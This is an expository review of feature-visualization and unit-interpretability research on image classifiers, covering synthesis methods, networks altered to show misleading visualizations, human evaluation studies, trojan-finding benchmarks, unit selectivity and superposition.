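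Olah and colleagues synthesised several images at once, without using photographs, and added a term that penalises similarity between them. For each image, the method multiplies the activations of every pair of channels at each position and adds up the products. The totals depend on which channels are active together but not on where, so moving an object to another corner doesn't count as a difference.

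A single image synthesised for one GoogLeNet unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. When a diversity term was added to produce varied images, some had no eyes, so fur seemed a better description. The photographs that excited the unit most supported this, and included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The diversity term can also make images differ by adding something irrelevant, which is why Olah and colleagues saw unrelated eyes appear.

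Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, argue that the full set of images that strongly excite a unit reveals more about it than the single best one. They found that methods that vary the starting point or sample randomly underestimate how varied these images are, even for units in fairly low layers. The similarity that *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reports among images for early-layer units may therefore be partly due to its method.

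### Matching activations instead of raising them

Pictures that maximise an activation often repeat the same fragment, like the fox ears in the early class images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids this by copying the distribution of activations in real reference images. For a class unit, these are photographs of the class, and for a hidden unit, they are the patches that excite it most. The method starts with a noise image and changes it until each channel in several layers has about the same mix of high and low values as in the references.

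The method compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations of 4, 1 and 9 at three positions in the new image, and the reference values are 2, 3 and 5. The lowest activation is matched to 2, the middle one to 3 and the highest to 5, so the targets for the three positions are 3, 2 and 5. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations and these targets. An image with twenty beaks would have too many high values in the beak channels, and the loss would push some of them down.

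For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. Otherwise, a picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass just because the birds in the reference patches stood on it.

The original network and a separate CLIP model each classified the class pictures. The table shows the percentage each model labelled correctly, for pictures made from a convolutional network and from a vision transformer.

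| Images | ResNet-50: original network | ResNet-50: CLIP | ViT-L-32: original network | ViT-L-32: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |

MACO's scores are much lower than those Fel and colleagues reported for other classifiers. The gap may be due to the two groups' different networks and image sizes, but it suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

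In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's class pictures as better matches for the class names, and the descriptions they wrote of the pictures were closer to the right class. For hidden units, they compared each picture with image crops that strongly excite the unit, and again preferred VITAL to MACO. This comparison gives VITAL an advantage, because VITAL searches for pictures whose activations match those of such crops.

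VITAL's loss contains no term for the target's own activation. When the target is a class, the search matches the activations that photographs of the class produce, whether or not those activations affect the class score. If every dumbbell in the reference photographs appeared with an arm, VITAL would tend to draw the arm even for a classifier that ignored arms. In this respect, the method is closer to inverting a group of photographs than to finding what excites a unit.

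### Sampling by activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues bring the activation back but don't maximise it. They extend their weighting of photographs to all possible images, which gives the distribution

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image *x* among natural images, and *s*(*x*) and β are, as before, its activation and the strength of the weighting. Suppose 1% of natural images contain a heart shape that gives an activation of 5, and the rest give 0. With β = 1, each heart image counts about 148 times as much as before, so hearts make up 60% of the samples. With β = 2, they make up 99.6%.

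The logarithm of *q*(*x*) is log *p*(*x*) + β*s*(*x*) plus a constant. Activation maximization with a penalty maximizes a similar sum, in which the penalty replaces log *p*(*x*). Zhou, Luo and colleagues instead draw samples, because the most probable image may be nothing like a typical one. If 155,000 pixel values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image is blank, with length zero as a vector, but almost every sample has a length close to 394.

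Their proof about cut-offs generalises to show that no other distribution with the same average activation is closer to natural images. If the activations of natural images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the formula raises the average activation by β and produces a distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from natural images is β²/2. Doubling the increase in activation therefore quadruples the divergence.

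The method draws samples with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, it estimates the finished image, computes the chosen feature's activation on that estimate, and adjusts the noisy image slightly along the gradient of that activation.

They tested this on 100 features extracted from DINOv3 with a variant of a sparse autoencoder, and tuned the methods to reach similar activations. On an automatic measure of image quality, their samples scored 0.58, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for a method that adjusts the text prompt of an image generator. Four human raters also scored how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The new sampler averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and the prompt method 1.95. The raters did not have to predict which new photographs would excite a feature, so a set of images could score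 well by clearly showing a concept other than the one the feature responds to.

In another experiment, Zhou, Luo and colleagues steered the samples towards a text prompt as well as a feature. Four of the resulting images had similar activations, between 16.1 and 17.7, but looked quite different depending on how closely they matched the prompt. The researchers take this as a warning against guiding the samples with text. Without a prompt, the diffusion model fills in whatever the feature doesn't determine, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images over unnatural ones that matter to the network.

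### Networks built to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their synthesised images had nothing to do with how they handle photographs. One design uses an existing unit *F* that responds to feathers and another, *D*, that responds to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by activation maximization. This is an easy task, because such images start as noise and never come to look like photographs. They then added the outputs of two new units:

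max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

With a very large *k*, the doughnut term is zero for every photograph, and the sum equals *F*. During activation maximization, the feather term is zero and the sum equals *D*. The resulting unit responds to photographs like a feather unit, but activation maximization produces an image of a doughnut. The researchers could also replace *D* with a fixed pattern such as the Mona Lisa. When they altered every class unit of a network in this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

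Their other design needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually excite units far more than any photograph does, as Xiao and Kreiman also found. The researchers therefore added units that stay at zero for photographs and become active only when excitation exceeds the level photographs produce. Synthesising an image to excite each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly the same picture every time, with no change in the network's accuracy.

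### Photographs and synthetic images inside the network

Few researchers study networks that someone has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. They synthesised an image for each class and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those of photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

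They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. This is a serious problem for anyone using a synthetic cat to trace how the network recognises cats, but it is weaker evidence that the picture misrepresents the final unit. Photographs of a class also share backgrounds and layouts, and a picture without these would score lower even if it showed exactly what excites the unit. The test covered only class units and the 2017 method, so priors that keep images closer to photographs might do better.

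### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well a perfect search would let us predict a unit's activation on other images. Suppose we know the unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. Guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, or even for functions that only increase as pixel values rise.

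Two units can share the same highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images even though they depend mainly on different pixels. For example, take images with two pixels, *a* and *b*, whose values lie between 0 and 1. If one unit's score is 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* and the other's is 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*, both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1). At (1, 0), however, the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.9.

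The theorem concerns guarantees for every possible image, so pictures may still help people predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs in networks trained on them. Participants in the MACO study predicted activations better with pictures than without. But because the theorem rules out a general guarantee, people have to be tested on each kind of unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

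### Manipulation by retraining

Anyone examining the network's architecture could find the circuits that Geirhos and colleagues added. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, therefore changed only the weights. They retrained a network so that the activation rises smoothly from the search's usual starting point to a peak at a chosen target image. A second training term kept the activations for ordinary images close to their original values.

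On this hill, the gradient always points at the target, and each step covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. If each step covers a tenth, about 0.5% of the original distance is left after 50 steps. The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked to some extent with random shifts and other priors. For small networks, the synthesised image matched the target almost perfectly. For a ResNet-50, it showed a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, but not the whole composition.

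The attacker has to know roughly where the search will start. An auditor who starts from a photograph might avoid the altered region, though the search could still enter it. Bareeva and colleagues propose a simple defence and report that it recovers what the feature actually responds to.

Other attacks also affect the results obtained with real photographs. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained networks to mislead people who interpret units by the images that excite them most. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that changes both the synthetic images and which photographs excite a unit most, so comparing the two does not protect against a determined attacker.

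Changed top photographs are less clearly deceptive. A unit's ranking of photographs depends only on its activations for them, so an attacker can't change the ranking without changing the unit's response to at least some of them. Bareeva and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an attack that preserves a network's accuracy but not its internal activations. Such an attack may have changed what the units do, in which case the new pictures could correctly show what they now do.

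## Do preferred images tell people what a unit does?

Researchers have tested whether preferred images help people in practice. Predicting an activation, naming a feature and finding a fault in a classifier are different tasks, and an image that helps with one may not help with the others.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of how well people can predict the activations of hidden units. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it as little as possible. Between the two sets were two new photographs from the ImageNet validation set, one among those that activated the channel most and one among those that activated it least. The participant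 had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel, then learned whether the choice was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The references were either photographs or images synthesised with the 2017 Fourier method. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references.

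The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two images people chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how units behave on natural images. That justifies the test for understanding behavior on natural images, but synthetic images might still better show what excites a unit outside the range of ordinary photographs.

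A second experiment, with 23 people and different channels, varied how many references they saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% if the image was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. With all 18 references, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. One photograph was about as useful as 18 synthetic images. The 13 non-experts did about as well as the ten experts.

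Both experiments used the same layout with 18 references, but accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower in the second, so the method's accuracy is not fixed at 82%. The researchers also made the test that produced the 82% figure as easy as they could. The right answer was always one of the roughly 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that most activated the channel.

### Covering part of a photograph

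Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond, while photographs also show things that merely accompany the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how hiding part of a photograph changes the unit's response.

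They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies of each, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels in both. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most. In the other, it was where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers and compared five groups of 50, who saw different references:

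| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | about 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped people, but no more than the alternatives did. Two of the researchers took the test in every condition and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores. A person who knew nothing about the channel could score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object. The reference images added only about four points to that.

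The weakness may lie more in the 2017 method than in synthetic images in general, because MACO images did better when Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on class scores.

The test has its own limits. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye or a leg, and the researchers tested channels from only nine layers and two types of branch within them. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the errors came from trials in which the difference was small.

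### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

A larger network has more units, so it might have a separate unit for each feature, which would make the units easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the forced-choice test on nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.

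At least 63 crowdworkers judged randomly chosen units from each network, and about 30 people saw each unit. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and kept the 76,000 that passed all their quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better with larger networks, larger training sets or more accurate classifiers. However, the researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so they could easily have missed smaller differences.

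Synthetic references were less useful than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. The synthetic ones were more useful for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, as one might expect if robust classifiers respond less to noise-like patterns. The researchers left synthetic images for vision transformers out of the comparison because the usual method didn't produce coherent ones.

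The most important result came when the researchers made the question slightly harder for two of the networks, by keeping the references the same but choosing the two new photographs from less extreme positions in the ranking. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of the others do, but more than 10,000 rank above it in a collection of over a million images. Even this change sharply lowered accuracy with photographs as references and brought it close to chance with synthetic images. People had learned to recognise the extremes, which tells them little about how the unit responds to most images.

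It might be unfair to expect more if the less extreme photographs excite the unit for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this by plotting the activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, but a unit that responds for two reasons can also produce a single peak. The unit we imagined earlier, which responded to dog faces and slightly less to wheels, would do so if we plotted its activations for equal numbers of each. References showing only dog faces would not help anyone tell that wheels excite it too.

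### Replacing the participants with a program

The comparison of nine networks cost about 12,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks.

Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers tuned to match human judgements. For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let *m*₊ be the result for the photograph that strongly activates the unit, and *m*₋ the result for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

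*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*m*₊ − *m*₋)))

where *k* sets how quickly the probability rises as the difference grows. Suppose the first photograph has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the second has 0.35 and 0.45. Then *m*₊ is 0.3, *m*₋ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.4. With *k* = 5, the estimated probability is 0.88. The unit's score is the average over 20 such trials. The researchers fitted only *k* to human answers, using 5% of the units that people had judged.

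Across individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. Because each unit's human accuracy was estimated from only about 30 answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict people's accuracy on untested units. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. When 236 people took the test on the chosen units, their accuracy was close to the predictions.

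The 835 networks had average scores between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best units scored about equally well in every network, and most of the difference between networks came from a minority of units that scored near chance. An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the features of sparse autoencoders.

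The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest the network first learns simple detectors for features such as colour, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

Even before training, the network scored above chance, and the images that excited its units suggested that the units depended heavily on colour. A high score therefore means that the images exciting a unit look alike and differ from the images that don't excite it, but not that the unit has learned anything useful for classification.

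The score also rises when the weakly activating images closely resemble one another, because *m*₋ is then low, even if the strongly activating references have nothing in common. This resemblance has little to do with what excites the unit, but people can use it too.

### Answering by elimination

In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. It is hard to tell what the strongly activating images have in common, but a participant can still reject the photograph that resembles the weakly activating images and choose the other.

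To measure how often this works, the researchers repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating references with uninformative photographs, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. They kept the weakly activating references. If people had relied only on understanding what excites a unit, they would have scored about 50%.

For ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Elimination therefore worked for both networks, but better for ResNet-50.

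This means raw scores can't be compared between models. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which suggested ResNet-50 was slightly easier to understand. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

The reversal depends on how we correct for elimination, however. Suppose people understand what excites the unit in a fraction *u* of trials and always answer those correctly. In the rest, they rely on elimination and succeed at the baseline rate *b*. Their accuracy is then *u* + (1 − *u*)*b*, which gives

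*u* = (accuracy − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This comes to 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control experiment shows that the original three-point difference isn't enough to rank one model above the other, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier to understand.

Elimination isn't entirely a flaw, since knowing what leaves a unit inactive is knowing something about it. But someone who calls the unit a "fur detector" claims to know what activates it. Elimination also can't explain all of the earlier results. Photographs were still more useful than synthetic images when Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating references, and the test with covered squares had no weakly activating references.

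### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong answer to eliminate. They applied them to features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from the last layers of six vision transformers. Two of the networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are general-purpose encoders about the size of ViT-B.

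To compare features with similar roles, the researchers ran the same 559 photographs through every network. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the predictions of a simple ImageNet classifier trained on the network's output. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. Participants saw a MACO picture for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active in them.

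In the first task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected to find the feature. The researchers scored each click by how the heatmap value there ranked among all the values in the heatmap. The lowest value scores 0, the average value 0.5 and the highest value 1. For example, if the average is higher than 70% of the pixel values and the clicked value is higher than 85%, the click ranks halfway between the average and the top, so it scores 0.75.

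In this example, a random click has an expected score of 0.40, not the 0.5 they describe as chance. It has a 70% chance of landing below the average, where scores average 0.25, and a 30% chance of landing above it, where they average 0.75. People also don't click at random, and clicking on the main object may often score points without any understanding of the feature. Repeating the task with uninformative references would measure how much this matters.

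In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched crops from the nine photographs, and called this score plausibility. The score averaged 0.19 when descriptions were paired with images of unrelated features. The researchers also measured agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

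The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Pointing scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
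| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four general-purpose encoders on pointing, plausibility and agreement. This may be because its last layer feeds directly into scores for classes with English names, so its features may be closer to things people have words for.

The size of the advantage is less certain. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility results depend less on which model is the judge. CLIP judged features that included its own, but six other models gave similar results as judges.

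People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Someone who feels sure of a feature's name may still be wrong. Similarly, in the study of nine networks, more confident answers were more often right for almost every network when the references were photographs, but for at most two networks when they were synthetic images.

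Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that how well people understand a network's features is unrelated to how well the network performs. They concluded this because none of the correlations with performance were significant. But with six networks, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, and the correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. These values fit the moderate negative relationship found across 835 networks at least as well as they fit no relationship.

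The strongest predictor was how concentrated a feature's heatmaps were. Networks whose features were active in smaller regions had higher pointing scores (correlation 0.91) and more plausible descriptions (correlation 0.99). DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 at pointing. This makes locality a plausible cause, but other differences between the two networks may explain the gap.

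### Finding a planted fault

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the unit or feature for the participant. Someone checking a classifier for faults has to work out which part to examine. They may also have no images that trigger the fault, in which case synthetic images should have an advantage over top photographs.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by planting 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. They retrained it on ImageNet with a small number of altered or mislabelled images, so that certain triggers led to a wrong label:

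- Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- Four were visual styles. Giving a piggy bank the look of jellybeans, for example, makes the classifier answer "ruler".
- Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which often makes it answer "cicada".

The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of validation images, and the object triggers on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Because the researchers knew each trigger, they could check whether a picture led people to the right one.

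One study compared nine ways of synthesising or assembling images. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per fault and picked the fault's trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. No method brought average accuracy above 50%, and none reliably revealed triggers that were styles. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods at once and did best overall, though not by a significant margin.

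Pictures of the target class made with the 2017 Fourier method did little to help people recognise the trigger. But activation maximization was among the better methods when a small network generated the image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Both searches maximized the same class score, so their success depended heavily on the image prior.

The best individual methods searched for patches that cause the wrong label when pasted into a photograph. Two made the patches with an image generator. A third, SNAFUE, searched natural images for patches with activations similar to those of the synthetic ones, then kept those that fooled the classifier most effectively. Photographs can therefore also help people find faults, if a search for the fault selects the ones they see.

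Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the class score. For each fault, Casper and colleagues selected the ten units in the next-to-last layer that most increased the target class's score. They suggest this was because the network detects a trigger through a pattern of activity across several units, and because the pictures also showed many features unrelated to the fault. If so, people could fail to find the trigger even with an accurate picture of every unit.

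The researchers also tested 16 alternative methods, which highlight the important parts of an existing image. Even when given images that already contained the trigger, most did little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

A real audit would be harder in some ways, because nobody would supply a list of eight options that includes the answer, and because planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, which are easier to find. The benchmark also has only 12 triggers, so its ranking of methods could change with a different set. Casper and colleagues caution that it is unclear how strongly a poor result should count against a method.

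They later invited other researchers to improve on these results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries that contributed new techniques and set a new record on the benchmark, but reports that helping people identify planted faults reliably remained challenging.

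## Single units or directions across units

Casper and colleagues suggested that their network detected planted triggers through patterns across several units. People who interpret a network one unit at a time assume that each unit also means something by itself. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit, so they are assuming that these axes are more likely to be meaningful than any other directions in that space.

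The alternative is to look at directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. If two units have activations of 5 and 10, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 3 + 8 = 11. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others.

### Random directions

Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the images that most activated a unit with those that had the highest values along a random direction. On MNIST, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for random directions in AlexNet also seemed to belong together. The researchers concluded that the space of activations, rather than the individual units, contains most of the meaning.

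*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* compares single units with directions across units by eye, without raters or a score. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, based on slides for a 2014 reading group, objects that people are very good at finding links between unrelated things. In one experiment, people given random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". The comparison lacks a control set of random images to measure how much meaning people would find in them.

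This objection is stronger for the photographs than for the digits. The top images for the direction with the lower-left loop were all 2s, and a random set of nine digits would all match only about once in 100 million tries. That direction did pick out similar images, although the "loop" may be the researchers' interpretation of what 2s have in common.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues replaced the judgement by eye with Network Dissection, their automatic comparison of units with labelled concepts. They took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaces the units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The number of concepts with a match fell by 80%, and smaller rotations lowered it by less. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

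The rotation doesn't remove any information. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's representation and *g* is the rest of the network, the scores are *g*(*f*(*x*)). Rotating the representation by a matrix *Q* gives *Qf*(*x*), and reversing the rotation before applying *g* gives the same scores.

To check that a network can also learn from the rotated version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected ones from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. A layer can therefore be about as useful for classification whether or not its units match concepts that people have names for.

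Rectification is a likely reason that individual units are special, because it acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the axes of a layer with rectified units a privileged basis. The word vectors in language systems have no privileged basis, since one could transform them all and undo the transformation in the next step. Szegedy and colleagues cited word vectors to support their conclusion, but the comparison is weak for a layer with rectified units.

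### Why both findings can hold

Suppose one unit responds to cats with activations between 5 and 10, and another responds to cars in the same range. Neither responds to the other's object. Along a direction that weights the cat unit by 0.8 and the car unit by 0.6, cats score between 4 and 8 and cars between 3 and 6. Every image that scores above 6 shows a cat, so the top nine images may look as coherent as the top nine for the cat unit alone. Further down the ranking, cats and cars are mixed.

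Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that produced the strongest responses, while Network Dissection also counts many weaker responses. Among the rotated directions that Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined, one combination of units detected heads, and its top images looked highly consistent. Over the whole collection, however, that combination matched the "head" labels less well than the best single unit did.

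The rotation test counts only matches with labelled concepts, and about a fifth as many remained after the rotation. Units therefore match these concepts much more often than random directions do. The earlier test shows that coherent top images alone do not establish that a unit is special.

### Deleting units

Whether a unit matches a concept is a separate question from whether the network needs it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted units by fixing their activations at zero and measured how much worse the network became. They wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. For each unit, they calculated a selectivity index:

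(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for buses and 2 for everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. The index is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much harm deleting it did. In a small network trained on MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units was no more harmful than deleting others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on selective units, or on finding the input that most excites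 a unit, may be misleading.

However, they measured selectivity for classes and note that the result may not extend to features. For example, a perfect fur detector that responds equally to half of 200 classes has a selectivity index of only about 0.34.

Deleting a unit can also greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses account for a drop of only about 0.1 points.

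For more than half of the units in the same layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some large losses would occur by chance among 365 classes, so the researchers deleted random directions for comparison. The losses from deleting units were more concentrated in particular classes. Deleting selective units also tended to cause the largest single-class losses, even though it reduced overall accuracy less. This answers much of the warning about single units, at least for people who want to know how a network recognises a particular class.

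In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out another weakness of deletion. If two units carry the same information, deleting either one may have no effect, even though the network needs that information. They therefore trained networks from the start with different amounts of selectivity, by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises it.

Reducing selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by more than 2%. On CIFAR-10, cutting a ResNet-20's average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every case. Selectivity also seemed to fall in combinations of units, so the networks had probably not just moved it there from single units.

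A network can evidently learn to classify well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. The bed unit is good evidence that this sometimes happens. The importance of selectivity may also depend on the stage of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

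The effect of selectivity also depends on how the images are altered. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested networks on images with corruptions such as noise. Reducing selectivity raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on these images from 13.5% to 17%, but made the network more vulnerable to small image changes chosen to cause errors.

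### Three features in two units

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as the GoogLeNet unit for cats, foxes and cars did. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units, so the features share units and interfere with one another.

The smallest interesting case has three features in two units. Elhage and colleagues show that if the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is to point them in three directions 120 degrees apart. The units in this example are not rectified, so their activations can be negative:

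| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

We can't identify a feature from the first unit's activation alone. An activation of −0.5 could mean B or C, and 0.5 could mean A at half strength or A and B together at full strength. If the features occur one at a time, the unit's top images will show A, but only because A happens to lie along its axis, and nothing in this example favours that orientation over another. If we turn all three directions by 30 degrees, the second unit's activation is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so its top images are a mixture of A and B.

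We can still recover the features if we know their directions. When only A is present, the values along the three feature directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and rectifying them gives 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both present, we get 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features at half their strength. But when all three are present, their contributions cancel and both units are zero, just as they would be if the image contained none of them.

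Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each of three features independently appears in 5% of images, about 5% of the images with any of them contain more than one. That share rises to 57% if each feature appears in half of the images.

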